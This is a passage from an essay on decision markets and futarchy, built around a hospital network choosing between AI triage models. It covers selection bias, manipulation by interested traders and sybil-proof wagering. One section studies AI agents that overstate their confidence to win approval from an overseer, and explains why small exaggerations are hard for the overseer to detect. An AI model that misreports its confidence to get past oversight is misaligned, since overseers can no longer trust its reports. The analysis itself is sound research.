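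Prepaid shares also leave the network with a liability it cannot cap in advance, since traders may buy any number of shares in the unlikely model. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take over this risk. An insurer would collect money whenever the network did not draw B and pay out heavily when it did. It would need a lot of capital but no opinion about triage, because its profit or loss would depend only on the draw. Its wealth would therefore support the market without moving the price.

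These problems matter less when decisions are small and frequent, because occasional bad draws then do little harm and large gains and losses average out. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scaled payments to train simulated agents on a task of this kind, in which a system repeatedly chooses an action based on the circumstances. The method is much less suited to a hospital network that makes four choices a year.

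### When the choice itself is a clue

Conditional prices can have decision selection bias even when traders are honest. The price of B estimates how well B does in the quarters when the network picks it, but the network wants to know how well B would do if it were picked now.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company that might dismiss its chief executive. Speculators know only the range of values the company's stock could take if the executive stays or goes, but the decision will depend on the true values. The price conditional on dismissal therefore averages over only the cases in which dismissal is right, so it can be much higher than the stock's value would be if the company dismissed the executive today.

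Selection bias is easiest to see with coins. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. If somebody will inspect B and flip it only if it has two heads, a share that pays 1 if B lands heads and is refunded if B isn't flipped is worth 1. But B would land heads only half the time if it were chosen without inspection. The blogger Dynomight tested this argument by running a real market on a trick coin. As predicted, the market favoured an option because of what its selection would reveal. Dynomight designed the market to expose the flaw, so the result shows that selection bias can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

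*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* traces the bias to information that arrives after traders set the prices and then influences the decision. Hanson had discussed this in talks since 1999. One remedy is to let the prices determine the decision as soon as the market closes. If officials make the decision, another is to let them trade, so that the prices already reflect what they know.

Some critics reply that a market can create the bias without any outside information, and call futarchy parasitic for this reason. Their best-known example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which wastes money but wins approval because traders think a country builds such things only in good times. The hospital could face a similar problem. Suppose half of all quarters are quiet and half are busy, and A is slightly better in both:

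| | Quiet quarter | Busy quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A meets the target | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Chance that B meets the target | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Suppose traders come to believe that the network picks B in 80% of quiet quarters and 20% of busy ones. A deployment of B is then a sign of a quiet quarter, so B's correct conditional price is 0.80 and A's is 0.58. The network deploys B, the worse model, and a trader who priced the models by their real effects would lose money. The belief also helps traders with private information about the coming quarter, who can use it to predict which market is likely to settle. The critics argue that traders gain from this arrangement while the organisation is harmed by the bad decisions.

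This argument assumes a link between the choice and the kind of quarter rather than deriving it from how people trade. A trader who was sure that the coming quarter would be quiet could buy A at 0.58, push its price above B's, and profit from its true chance of 0.90. The false pattern can therefore last only while nobody has both the confidence and the money to break it. The critics would answer that nobody is confident when information is scattered and uncertain, which is when an organisation most needs a market.

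Evidence from real organisations is thin. In the mid-2000s, Ford let employees bet on whether customers would like certain car features. It would settle bets only on features that it put through market research. Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied these markets and found that traders were too optimistic about features trading at low and middling prices. Selection bias would explain this, since employees might assume that Ford would pay to test an in-car vacuum cleaner only if it had some merit, but so would ordinary enthusiasm for the company's products.

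Hanson and others have also suggested making a small share of decisions, perhaps 1% or 5%, at random. The critics are right that this does little by itself. In the example above, the gap between the prices would shrink only from 0.22 to 0.21 if the network made 5% of its choices by coin flip. Settling only the bets on the random decisions would remove the bias, but traders would tie up their money for a very small chance of being paid.

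Scaled payments do much better. Suppose a lottery chooses B with a probability of 80% in quiet quarters and 20% in busy ones, and a successful share pays 1 divided by that probability. A successful prepaid share in B pays 1.25 in a quiet quarter and 5 in a busy one, so a share in B is worth 0.68 on average. A share in A is worth 0.70. Both prices now equal the models' real average chances, and A is correctly ahead. A payment scheme can therefore reveal causal effects and still let the organisation act on them most of the time, so the critics' claim that no scheme can do both is too strong. However, a real lottery with known odds has to make the choice, and the organisation has to accept the larger bets described above.

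### Asking for a recommendation

The network could avoid lotteries by asking for less information. If it pays an expert 10 units when the deployed model meets its target, an expert who knows both models expects 8 units from A and 7.5 from B, and so recommends A. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) showed that this kind of payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. By offering shares at a range of prices, the network can also learn how likely the expert thinks A is to succeed, because the expert will buy every share priced below what they think it is worth.

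The network learns nothing reliable about B, or about anything else that might happen under A. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that an organisation cannot strictly reward honesty about such details without distorting the recommendation. Hudson adds that the organisation must be able to state its goal as a number, which would be difficult for a hospital weighing shorter waits against missed emergencies. The payment could also go wrong if the chosen action changed what the organisation wanted or how honestly it reported the results.

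The expert needs no money of their own, so wealth gives nobody an advantage. But the network must find a well-informed expert instead of letting anyone trade. It could hire a second expert to forecast the outcome of whichever model the first one recommends. The second expert would have no influence over the choice, so they could receive an ordinary proper score. Both experts would then have reason to be honest even if they knew different things, but this would not combine their knowledge.

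### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecaster paid for accuracy also tends to prefer predictable outcomes. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Under a logarithmic score, an honest forecast earns −0.693 on average for the first action and −0.562 for the second. A lone forecaster therefore gains by understating the better action's chance of success so that the decision maker takes the worse one. In the extreme case, the forecaster would do best if the decision maker chose a triage model that was certain to fail.

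Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and pay each one their own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the network towards a predictable model then doesn't benefit a forecaster, because everyone else's score rises too. Forecasters can earn more only by being more accurate than the others about the model that the network deploys.

In the main version of the decision rule, the network compares the most favourable forecast for each model and deploys the model whose forecast is highest. If one forecaster falsely gives A a chance of 0.20 and the other honestly gives it 0.80, the network still deploys A and the liar is penalised for the error. If one forecaster exaggerates B's chances enough to get it deployed, the other can tell the truth about B and win the difference in scores. Hudson proves that the network deploys the best model in every equilibrium, where no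 forecaster could do better by changing only their own report. The rule doesn't need a lottery. With two forecasters, averaging the forecasts also works for decision makers whose preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can fail unless several forecasters can coordinate to correct an error.

Forecasters still have only a weak incentive to be honest about the rejected model, since forecasts about it do not affect anyone's payment. Hudson can make honesty strictly best by having the network pick a model the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one, but this would be reckless if the disagreements came from honest mistakes.

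The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which removes most of the reason for having a market. In the hospital example, one engineer knows about children and another knows about night shifts, and the theorem does not show that scoring them against each other would combine what they know. The method is more promising for checking AI forecasters that have seen the same data. In a simple simulated environment, Hudson found that training models this way improved their accuracy and the resulting decisions. It also removed manipulative behavior the models had already learned, and worked faster than taking away the incentive to manipulate. The two forecasters must have separate interests, because if one company owned both, their payments would always add up to zero and the company could steer the decision without losing money.

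### When the best rule for the overseer makes honesty unprofitable

An AI agent can face the same conflict without a market. Before acting, the agent states how confident it is of success, and an overseer approves the action if that confidence is high enough. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that receives a proper score for the accuracy of its stated confidence and also benefits from approval.

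Suppose triage model A wants to rank patients without a nurse checking its work. A correct ranking gains the network 1 unit, a wrong one loses it 4, and using the nurse yields 0. The network should therefore approve A when its chance of being right is above 0.80 and not when it is below. If approval rose in a straight line with stated confidence, the network would treat chances of 0.79 and 0.81 almost alike. To separate them, approval has to rise steeply somewhere, and an agent just below that point gains by exaggerating its confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever the network could in principle separate good cases from bad ones perfectly, the overseer's best rule always makes honest reporting unprofitable for some agents.

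The exaggeration is predictable, though, so the overseer can allow for it. Suppose the score penalises the agent by the square of the gap between its stated and true confidence, and approval is worth 0.01 on the same scale. An agent can then exaggerate by up to 0.10 before the penalty exceeds the value of approval. If the network sets the bar at 0.90, an agent whose true chance is 0.80 would break even by claiming 0.90. An agent at 0.78 would lose 0.0144 by making the same claim, more than approval is worth, so it doesn't try. The network therefore approves exactly the intended cases, those with a true chance of at least 0.80, even though many of the reports are false. Raising the chance of approval steadily from zero at a stated confidence of 0.85 to certainty at 0.90 also works, but a gentler slope does not.

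*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) applies this to trained AI agents. When some tasks are beyond an agent's reliable ability, it cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without asking permission. It can do any two of the three, but it must then ask for help when unsure, overstate its confidence or stick to safe tasks. The researchers tested five predictions in 540 configurations of an experiment that generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. All five held, with effects of 1.1 to 5.4 standard deviations, though the method behind the largest figures overstates them. The results also held for two more families of open-weight models.

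Small exaggerations are hard to detect because the number of cases an overseer must check grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so detecting one half as large takes four times as many checks. Lotteries with scaled payments don't help either, because they work by adjusting what the decision maker pays, and here the agent gains from the approval itself.

To set the bar correctly, the overseer has to know how much that approval is worth to the agent. If it were worth 0.09 instead of 0.01, any agent with a true chance of at least 0.70 could claim complete certainty to win approval and be no worse off. No bar would then exclude all agents below 0.80 without also excluding some above it.

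## Traders who gain from the decision itself

A company that sells triage software can treat its losses in the hospital's market as a sales expense if its trades win it the contract. Whether this works depends mostly on the traders who could profit by betting against the company.

### How a manipulator can make prices more accurate

Robin Hanson has long argued that such companies do little harm and may even help. His blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* treats a manipulator as a kind of noise trader, someone who trades for reasons unrelated to what the shares are worth. Noise traders lose money on average, and their losses attract better-informed traders.

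*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) puts this argument into a standard model of financial markets. Informed traders, noise traders and a manipulator all place orders, and whoever sets the price sees only the total. Suppose everyone expects the supplier of model A to buy about 40 shares whatever it knows. A total of 40 shares then contains no new information, so the price doesn't change. If the supplier buys 60, the price rises too far, and if it buys 20, the price falls too far. On average its buying doesn't raise the price, but it cannot stop, because the others would take that as bad news.

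The unpredictable part of the supplier's buying works like any other noise. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the noise lets an informed trader hide a bet twice as large and earn twice as much, while the price stays exactly as accurate. The higher profit then leads more people to study the question, and their trades make the price more accurate.

This result depends on informed traders having plenty of money and not minding risk. They must also know how strongly the manipulator wants to move the price, though not the target price, and have time to do research before the market closes.

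Even if all of that holds, the theorem is about average accuracy, and the hospital makes one decision at a time. If the supplier wants A chosen more than the other traders think, A wins when it should lose, and if they overestimate how much the supplier wants it, they push A's price too low and B wins instead. These errors cancel out in the average price, but either one leaves the hospital with the wrong model.

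### When the interested trader knows the most

In Hanson and Oprea's model, other traders can find out what the shares are worth. But a software supplier often has test results that nobody else has. Chen, Gao and colleagues studied this situation in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, using an LMSR market with two traders. The first trader has private information and also gains from a high closing price. The second sees the first trader's trade before making the final trade.

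Suppose a private test has told A's supplier whether A's chance of meeting the target is 0.70 or only 0.40. The market opens at 0.50 with b at 100, and the network will deploy A if it closes at 0.70 but not if it closes at 0.40. If the second trader believed a bid of 0.70, a supplier with the bad result would make that bid too, since deployment is worth 50 units to the supplier and the lie costs only 19 on average. The second trader therefore can't tell from a bid of 0.70 which result the supplier got.

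A supplier with the good result can still prove it by bidding A up to 0.84. A supplier with the bad result would lose 50 units on average by bidding that high, which is as much as deployment is worth to it. The supplier with the good result loses only about 6 units by exaggerating, because 0.84 is closer to the truth. The second trader, now convinced, moves the price back down to 0.70 and collects the 6 units. Chen and colleagues compare this to job applicants who prove their ability with a degree that weaker applicants would find not worth the effort.

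Proving honesty becomes much more expensive as the stake grows. If deployment were worth 1,000 units, the supplier would have to push A's price to within 0.00000002 of certainty. This would take about 1,710 units of capital, and the supplier would lose 473 of them on average. A small company with an excellent model and 500 units of capital could not afford this, so the ability to prove honesty would depend on wealth.

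The network also can't count on traders to reach this pattern. Chen and colleagues found other equilibria in which the supplier makes the same bid whatever its test showed, so the others learn nothing from it. When a supplier with a bad result has much more to gain from being believed than one with a good result, no bid can distinguish the two. The model also assumes that the market settles no matter what the network decides.

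The proof fails for large stakes if the second trader doesn't know whether the first has a stake. An independent engineer with a good result would bid 0.70, and a supplier with a bad result can copy that bid. The second trader has to discount the bid because it could have come from either, so the market also loses some of the honest engineer's information. Uncertainty about the manipulator's aims helped in Hanson and Oprea's model by creating profits for informed traders, but it does harm here because the suspect trader is the only source of the information. A hospital that relies on suppliers' own tests should make them disclose their stakes and trade under their own names.

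A trader's stake can also come from another market. Chen and colleagues describe a model by Dimitrov and Sami in which a trader misleads someone in one market and profits by correcting that person's mistake in a related one. Falsely moving a price from 0.50 to 0.70 with b at 100 loses 8.7 units on average. If another trader copies the false price into a market with b at 1,000, correcting it there earns 87. A small decision market attached to a large betting exchange would be exposed to this, though a wary trader would not copy the price.

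Some traders can change the outcome itself. The nurses who use model A, for example, have some control over whether it meets its target. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who bet on an outcome and then each cast half the votes that determine it. When the second person is likely to trade, the first moves an LMSR price from 0.50 to exactly 0.80. At that price, the second does just as well by pushing the price to 1 and voting for the outcome as by voting against it. With b at 100, the first earns 47 units and the second 22. The price of 0.80 was fixed in advance and contains almost no information about what either of them knew. The price is more informative when the second person will probably stay out of the market and vote honestly.

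### What it costs to win a contract

Suppose deployment is worth 1,000 units to A's supplier. A is priced at 0.50 and B at 0.54, and both prices are accurate. The supplier can get A deployed by raising A's price to 0.55. With b at 100, this trade takes 10.5 units of capital and loses about 0.5 units on average.

The network could raise b until the expected loss equals the value of the contract. The required b is the stake divided by the KL divergence between the right price and the false one, which gives the following figures for a market that opens at 0.50:

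| Price A must reach | Expected loss with b at 100 | b needed to deter the supplier | Network's maximum loss at that b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 5,000,000 | 3,500,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 199,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.70 | 8.7 | 11,500 | 7,950 |
| 0.80 | 22.3 | 4,480 | 3,110 |

To protect a choice worth 1,000 units to the supplier, the network would have to risk 138,000 units. For a closer contest, the amount would be impractically large. The sponsor therefore cannot protect the choice with liquidity alone.

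Other traders can do it far more cheaply. Suppose the supplier holds A at 0.55 by offering to buy any number of shares at that price. Each share is worth 0.50, so the supplier loses 0.05 per share and must buy 20,000 shares before it has lost 1,000 units. To sell that many, the other traders must put up 0.45 per share, or 9,000 units in total, while the supplier must put up 11,000. A wins if the sellers run out of money before the supplier does.

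Careful sellers would need to be much richer than that. A Kelly bettor who is sure the right price is 0.50 would stake only an eleventh of their wealth at 0.55, so the sellers would need a combined wealth of about 99,000 units. They would also have to trust their own estimate while a company that knows the software well keeps buying. If they push A back below B, the network refunds all bets on A, so the supplier's failed attempt costs it nothing.

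The supplier could instead bet against B, pushing B's price from 0.54 to 0.49. The network then deploys A and refunds every bet on B, including the supplier's. The supplier has tied up 9.7 units for a while and lost nothing. Raising b increases the amount the supplier has to tie up, but the supplier still loses nothing. With b at 199,000, it would tie up about 19,300 units and get them all back.

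The supplier's move is free only if nobody reverses it. If other traders buy B back up to 0.54, the network deploys B, and the supplier's false bets lose 0.5 units on average with b at 100. But these traders have less reason to act than those who sell overpriced shares in A, who get paid when the manipulation succeeds. Buyers of B get paid only when it fails, so someone who can only afford to raise B from 0.49 to 0.495 gets a refund and no profit unless others raise the price enough for B to be deployed. A lottery with scaled payments would make the supplier pay for its false bets against B whichever model won the contract, but the average cost would still be only 0.5 units.

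When b is 100, a trader who reverses a five-point push in A's price earns about half a unit on average, and only if A still wins. The trade would therefore be worthwhile only for an AI agent that could study the question for less than that.

### Compensating people for their stake

If the network cannot make manipulation expensive, its payments might still remove the motive. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely. The mayor asks a forecaster whose relative owns the hall, which gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The paper's rule pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever they gain from the decision. The deduction cancels the gain, so the forecaster's total return depends only on accuracy. Every payment rule that makes honesty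 the best policy for such a forecaster has this form.

The deduction for A's supplier would be 1,000 units whenever the network deployed A. An employer can impose such a deduction on its staff, but a supplier would refuse to take part. To ensure that outside experts are always willing to take part, the network has to leave them at least as well off as under their favourite decision. It would have to pay A's supplier about 1,000 units when the network chose B, and B's supplier a similar sum when it chose A. The subsidy grows in proportion to the number of experts with a stake in the decision. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting people whose stakes are small or whose interests match the decision maker's. The network could also shrink the supplier's stake by bargaining harder. If the contract left the supplier 100 units of profit instead of 1,000, the b needed to deter it would fall by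 a factor of ten.

Compensation helps even if the network knows the stake only roughly. Suppose it knows each stake to within a 50-unit range and always deducts the lowest value in that range. An expert can then gain at most 50 units by lying, and setting b to about 9,950 is enough to rule out five-point distortions, compared with 199,000 without compensation. Boutilier adds that the penalties for lying need to be steep only near the forecast at which the decision changes.

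All this applies to forecasts of things that everyone will observe whatever the decision, such as rain. It does not cover forecasts about the model that the hospital rejects. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives another example, the sales of an electric car that a carmaker decides not to build.

The previous section's remedy, requiring a higher price before deploying A, works only when stakes are small. If the network wanted to deploy A whenever A's chance was above 0.50, and b was 100, a supplier with 1,000 units at stake would force the required price to within a billionth of certainty, higher than any honest trader would bid. Lovén and Tarkoma show that when a workable threshold exists, charging an agent for approval produces honest reports but no better decisions than raising the required price.

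### What happened when researchers tried it

The early laboratory results supported Hanson. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which half the traders earned a bonus for high prices. The others knew that such traders existed, but not who they were. The manipulators bid prices up, the others compensated by accepting lower ones, and prices were as accurate as they were without manipulators. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who had to forecast values from the prices alone, and gave some traders a stake in those forecasts. These traders tried to distort the prices, but the forecasts were no less accurate.

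Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, got the opposite result. Their manipulators had plenty of money and cared only about misleading the forecasters, and they destroyed the information in prices. They mainly distorted the prices of completed trades, so a decision maker might still have learned something from unaccepted offers.

In the largest field test, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made random bets in 817 markets on the website Manifold, where users traded in a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, the researchers pushed the price up or down by five points or did nothing. This created a 10-point gap between the average prices of the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. The gap shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

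Some markets recovered better than others:

| Feature | Share of the gap gone after a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the 24 hours before the bet | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median trading volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but all the differences are in the same direction. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, almost two thirds of the gap remained after a week.

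These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers left out any that would have cost more than $2 to move. In a follow-up, they spent an average of $15.72 on each of 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They pushed prices by four points this time, and the effect was still visible six days later, although it seemed to fade somewhat faster. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts.

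A manipulator whose effect on the price faded quickly would have to trade just before the close. But if only a quarter of the effect disappears within a week, A's supplier could raise the price by 6.7 points a week early and still have it five points higher at the close. With b at 100, the supplier's expected loss would be 0.9 units instead of 0.5.

Earlier field studies found much shorter effects. Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The odds recovered within about 20 minutes. In 1999, a party in Berlin emailed its members urging them to buy its shares in an election market, but this moved the price only temporarily.

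The traders' own knowledge explains much of the disagreement. In the laboratory they held private clues about the value, and at the racetrack they had probably studied the horses, so they had grounds to reject a strange price. On Manifold, the price was often the best estimate traders had. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a market never recovers if its traders adopt the current price as their belief. With only 11 traders, even those who ignore the price reverse only about 40% of a push, because each one stops betting when the risk becomes uncomfortable.

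It also matters whether traders know to expect manipulation. Traders in the Hanson experiment knew that half of their opponents wanted high prices. Manifold's users did not know that anyone was placing random bets, so the extra noise gave them no reason to do more research. Deck and colleagues also found that knowledge doesn't help traders who lack the money to act on it. The hospital's market would have few traders and no outside estimate, so it would probably resemble the less active Manifold markets more than the racetrack.

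### Two large bets on presidents

During the 2012 US presidential election, one trader on the exchange Intrade supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks and lost roughly 4 million dollars. The motive remains unknown, but Rothschild and Sethi, who studied the account's trades, thought the trader might have been trying to make Romney's campaign look healthier than it was. If so, the traders on the other side collected the 4 million, as Hanson would predict. But Romney's chances looked better on Intrade than on its larger rival Betfair throughout, and 4 million dollars is a small part of the cost of a presidential campaign.

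In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that $30 million of bets on Donald Trump had moved the price on Polymarket. Many observers suspected another attempt to create momentum. The bettor, a French trader, told the newspaper that the aim was profit. The trader had paid for private polls asking how people expected their neighbours to vote, believing that some Trump supporters would not admit their own preference. Trump won, and the trader made tens of millions of dollars.

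Someone who pays for original research and stakes a fortune on it is doing what a prediction market is meant to encourage, although one correct bet does not prove that the polls were any good. A rule that cancelled all large, one-sided bets would have stopped both traders, and a limit on each person's bets would have the same drawback.

### Proposals that pay the proposer

Some blockchain-based organisations use conditional markets to decide whether to approve spending. In asset futarchy, as this is called, people trade the organisation's own token in two markets, one that counts if a proposal passes and one that counts if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is sufficiently higher in the first market. The author of a proposal is often the person it would pay, and so often stands to gain from the decision apart from any trading profit.

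The best-known example of a decision market resisting manipulation comes from MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain. Someone reportedly put 250,000 dollars into trying to push through a proposal that would have benefited them, and failed. Conditional trades are void when a proposal fails, so the proposer probably got most of the money back after a few days. The episode suggests that other traders can defeat such an attempt, but it does not show that a failed attempt is expensive.

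A 2026 post on the Ethereum research forum, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, argues that many attacks would succeed. In its main example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that the organisation does not need. The token will be worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes, but the rules require a token price of $1.02 for the proposal to pass. The proposer holds the price there by buying every token that others want to sell, overpaying by $0.04 on each.

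The proposer would have to buy 25 million tokens before losing 1 million dollars. If others sell only 10 million, the attack costs 400,000 dollars and makes a profit of 600,000. The proposer must be rich, because buying those 10 million tokens takes 10.2 million dollars. If the two-cent drop reflects only the 1 million dollar payment, there are 50 million tokens in all, and the owners of half of them would have to sell to stop the attack.

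Token holders may not want to sell. Someone who thinks the token is worth $1.20 will not sell it for $1.02 just because the organisation is about to waste 2 cents. Letting people sell borrowed tokens would bring in traders who own none, but those traders would take the risk that the work is more valuable than it looks.

Proposers can exploit that risk by being vague. In another example from the post, a proposal to spend 750,000 dollars keeps the business partner's name secret. A sceptic who sells a million tokens expects to gain 26,000 dollars if the deal is bad but lose 60,000 if it is good. With a 60% chance that it is bad, selling loses 8,400 dollars on average, so even someone who thinks the deal is probably bad won't push the price down by selling.

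A proposer can also wait to see how heavily others sell against the proposal before deciding whether to do the promised work. Suppose the work costs 180,000 dollars and pays 300,000, and that if the proposer skips it, they overpay by 3 cents for each token they buy to hold up the price. If others sell 4 million tokens, buying them loses the proposer 120,000 dollars, which is less than the work costs, so the proposer skips the work. If others sell 10 million, the loss would be 300,000 dollars, so the proposer does the work, which makes the tokens worth their price.

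A participant can also use a threat to get a proposal passed, without making any false bids. For example, a company that provides trading liquidity asks for 500,000 dollars for services worth 100,000 and makes it known that it will withdraw if refused. The token is worth 99 cents if the organisation pays and 96.5 cents if it refuses, so the proposal passes even when traders bid honestly.

A reader of the post replied that after the first kind of attack, the token's price should fall by far more than the 2% taken, because a successful raid shows that the organisation can be raided. The reader would expect a discount of 5% to 10%. At 5%, the proposer overpays by 7 cents per token, or 700,000 dollars for 10 million tokens, and still makes a profit. At 10%, the overpayment rises to 1.2 million dollars and the attack fails.

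The post's author answered that a successful raid mostly reveals an existing weakness, and that the market decides the next proposal separately. That hardly matters for deterrence, because a trader who expects the token to be worth 90 cents if the proposal passes will sell at $1.02 whatever the reason. The author concedes that this protects the organisation. The author's stronger objection is that an owner who values the token at $1.20 would still value it at $1.08 after a 10% discount, and would still not sell. The larger discount therefore works best when many owners value the token close to its market price, or when outsiders with money can bet against it.

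The author's remedy is a reviewer who rejects vague, threatening or one-sided proposals before trading starts. The reviewer would stop several of these attacks, but could also approve proposals they profit from and block competing ones.

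## Capping influence, and the problem of multiple accounts

A reviewer can reject a dishonest proposal, but has no grounds to stop a rich trader who is honestly wrong about model B. To keep money from turning into influence, the hospital network would have to limit how much each participant's money counts. In practice, it can only apply that limit to each account, and one participant can open several.

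### Dividing a pool by accuracy

A wagering mechanism replaces trading with a single round. Each participant submits a forecast and a stake without seeing anyone else's, and once the outcome is known, the organiser divides the pool by accuracy. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed this payment:

profit = stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score)

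Any proper score between 0 and 1 will do. A common choice is 1 minus the square of the error, where the error is the forecast's distance from 1 if B meets its target and from 0 if it misses. Suppose three people forecast B's performance:

| | Stake | Forecast | Profit if B meets target | Profit if B misses | Average profit if the true chance is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 0.60 | −1.11 | +3.49 | +0.73 |
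| Nurse | 10 | 0.50 | −2.01 | +4.59 | +0.63 |
| B's supplier | 80 | 0.90 | +3.12 | −8.08 | −1.36 |

If B meets its target, the three score 0.84, 0.75 and 0.99. The weighted average is 0.951 because most of the money is the supplier's, so the supplier gains 80 × (0.99 − 0.951) = 3.12 units, which the other two pay.

Lambert and colleagues proved that this formula has seven properties. The pool pays out exactly what it takes in, payments don't depend on participants' names, and honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. Nobody who reports honestly expects to lose, by their own estimate of the odds. A bigger stake increases a participant's expected profit or loss. If one participant changes their forecast and expects to earn more, nobody else expects to earn more. The last property is sybilproofness, which means that splitting a stake among several accounts changes nobody's payment.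 If the supplier enters eight accounts with 10 units each, every account gains 0.39 or loses 1.01, and the totals are the same as before.

Simpler formulas lack this protection. For example, Hudson's method of scoring forecasters against each other subtracts the plain average of the other participants' scores from each participant's own. In a group of three, someone who forecasts better than the other two would earn a third more by entering the same forecast from a second account.

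The weighted formula treats eight accounts like one because it depends only on how much money is staked, so it does nothing to restrain the rich. It also leaves the network with three separate forecasts to combine. Weighting them by stake gives 0.83, the same as the wealth-weighted price of a market among Kelly bettors. A plain average gives 0.67, but the supplier can raise that back to 0.83 by using the eight accounts. Under the formula, splitting earns the supplier no extra profit but also costs nothing, so a supplier who wants influence more than profit can still do it.

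Participants can also risk much less than they stake. The supplier put in 80 units and could lose only 8.08. Lambert and colleagues showed that no mechanism with the five main properties can return more than 100% on a stake, and that anyone who forecasts a probability other than 0 or 1 is sure to get some of their money back. They also describe a version with unlimited winnings, but honest reporting is not always the best strategy in that version.

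A participant with capital can even make money without knowing anything about the outcome. Chen, Devanur and colleagues, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, noticed that when participants disagree, someone can guarantee a profit by entering a forecast somewhere between theirs. In the example, a newcomer who guessed the other reports and entered 0.83 would gain 0.18 units on a stake of 10 whether B succeeded or failed. With a stake of 1,000, the guaranteed gain would be 1.83 units.

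The honesty result assumes that participants do not revise their beliefs because of what others bet. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) found that people who do learn from others may report something slightly different from what they believe, and that this bias shrinks as each person's share of the money approaches zero. It would therefore be a bigger concern in a pool where one participant holds 80%. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a later mechanism with a paying client that is also sybilproof. Its honesty guarantee covers only participants who have too little information or influence to manipulate the payments, and a very wealthy participant may not meet that condition.

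Blockchain organisations that give each token one vote show how concentrated proportional influence can become. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) examined 52 that let token holders lend their votes to delegates. In the median organisation, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated votes and the top ten held about 98%. In about two thirds of the organisations where the researchers could check, the largest delegate had enough votes to meet the minimum turnout alone. Some of this power comes from small holders who chose to delegate, and the researchers caution that the concentration is not evidence of capture.

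### Why a discount for large stakes backfires

Counting large stakes at a discount would restrain the rich, but it also rewards them for splitting their stakes across accounts if accounts are free and the network weights each account only by its stake. Under such a discount, one account with 100 units counts for less than 100 accounts with 1 unit each. Splitting is pointless only if the single account counts for at least as much as the 100 small ones, so no formula can both restrain the rich and make splitting pointless.

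| How an account's stake counts | One account with 100 units | 100 accounts with 1 unit each |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 | 100 |
| Square root | 10 | 100 |
| In full, up to a limit of 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Square | 10,000 | 100 |

If influence is the square of the stake, participants have no reason to split their stakes across accounts, but they do have a reason to pool them with other people. Two people with 10 units each have a total influence of 200 if they stake separately and 400 if they pool. The rich also gain even more influence than under the proportional rule.

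In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) proved a related result for Bitcoin miners, who compete with computing power instead of stakes. The proportional rule is the only one that pays out the whole reward, treats all miners alike and gives nobody a reason to split up or join forces. This holds for miners who care only about average income. If miners dislike risk and the reward goes to one winner at random, every rule that pays anything gives them a reason to split or to pool, which helps explain why real miners form pools. Dividing each reward among the miners in proportion to their computing power solves this problem, but large miners keep their advantage.

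A discount that only some people evade can be worse than no discount. Suppose one trader has 100 units and ten others have 10 each. The rich trader has 50% of the influence under the proportional rule and 24% under the square-root rule. If only that trader splits their units across 100 accounts, their share under the square-root rule rises to 76%. If everyone splits into accounts of 1 unit, it returns to 50%, the same as under the proportional rule, but the network has 200 accounts to manage.

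The argument assumes that accounts are free, that the network has no information about them except their stakes, and that it always distributes the same total reward. A network can drop the last assumption, but it may then have to withhold most of the reward. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives a sybil-proof rule for sharing a reward without favouring participants with more capital. Each of n accounts receives the full reward divided by 2^(n−1), so every extra account halves what the others get. Two honest participants would share the whole reward, but ten would share only about 2% of it.

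### Position limits and quadratic rules

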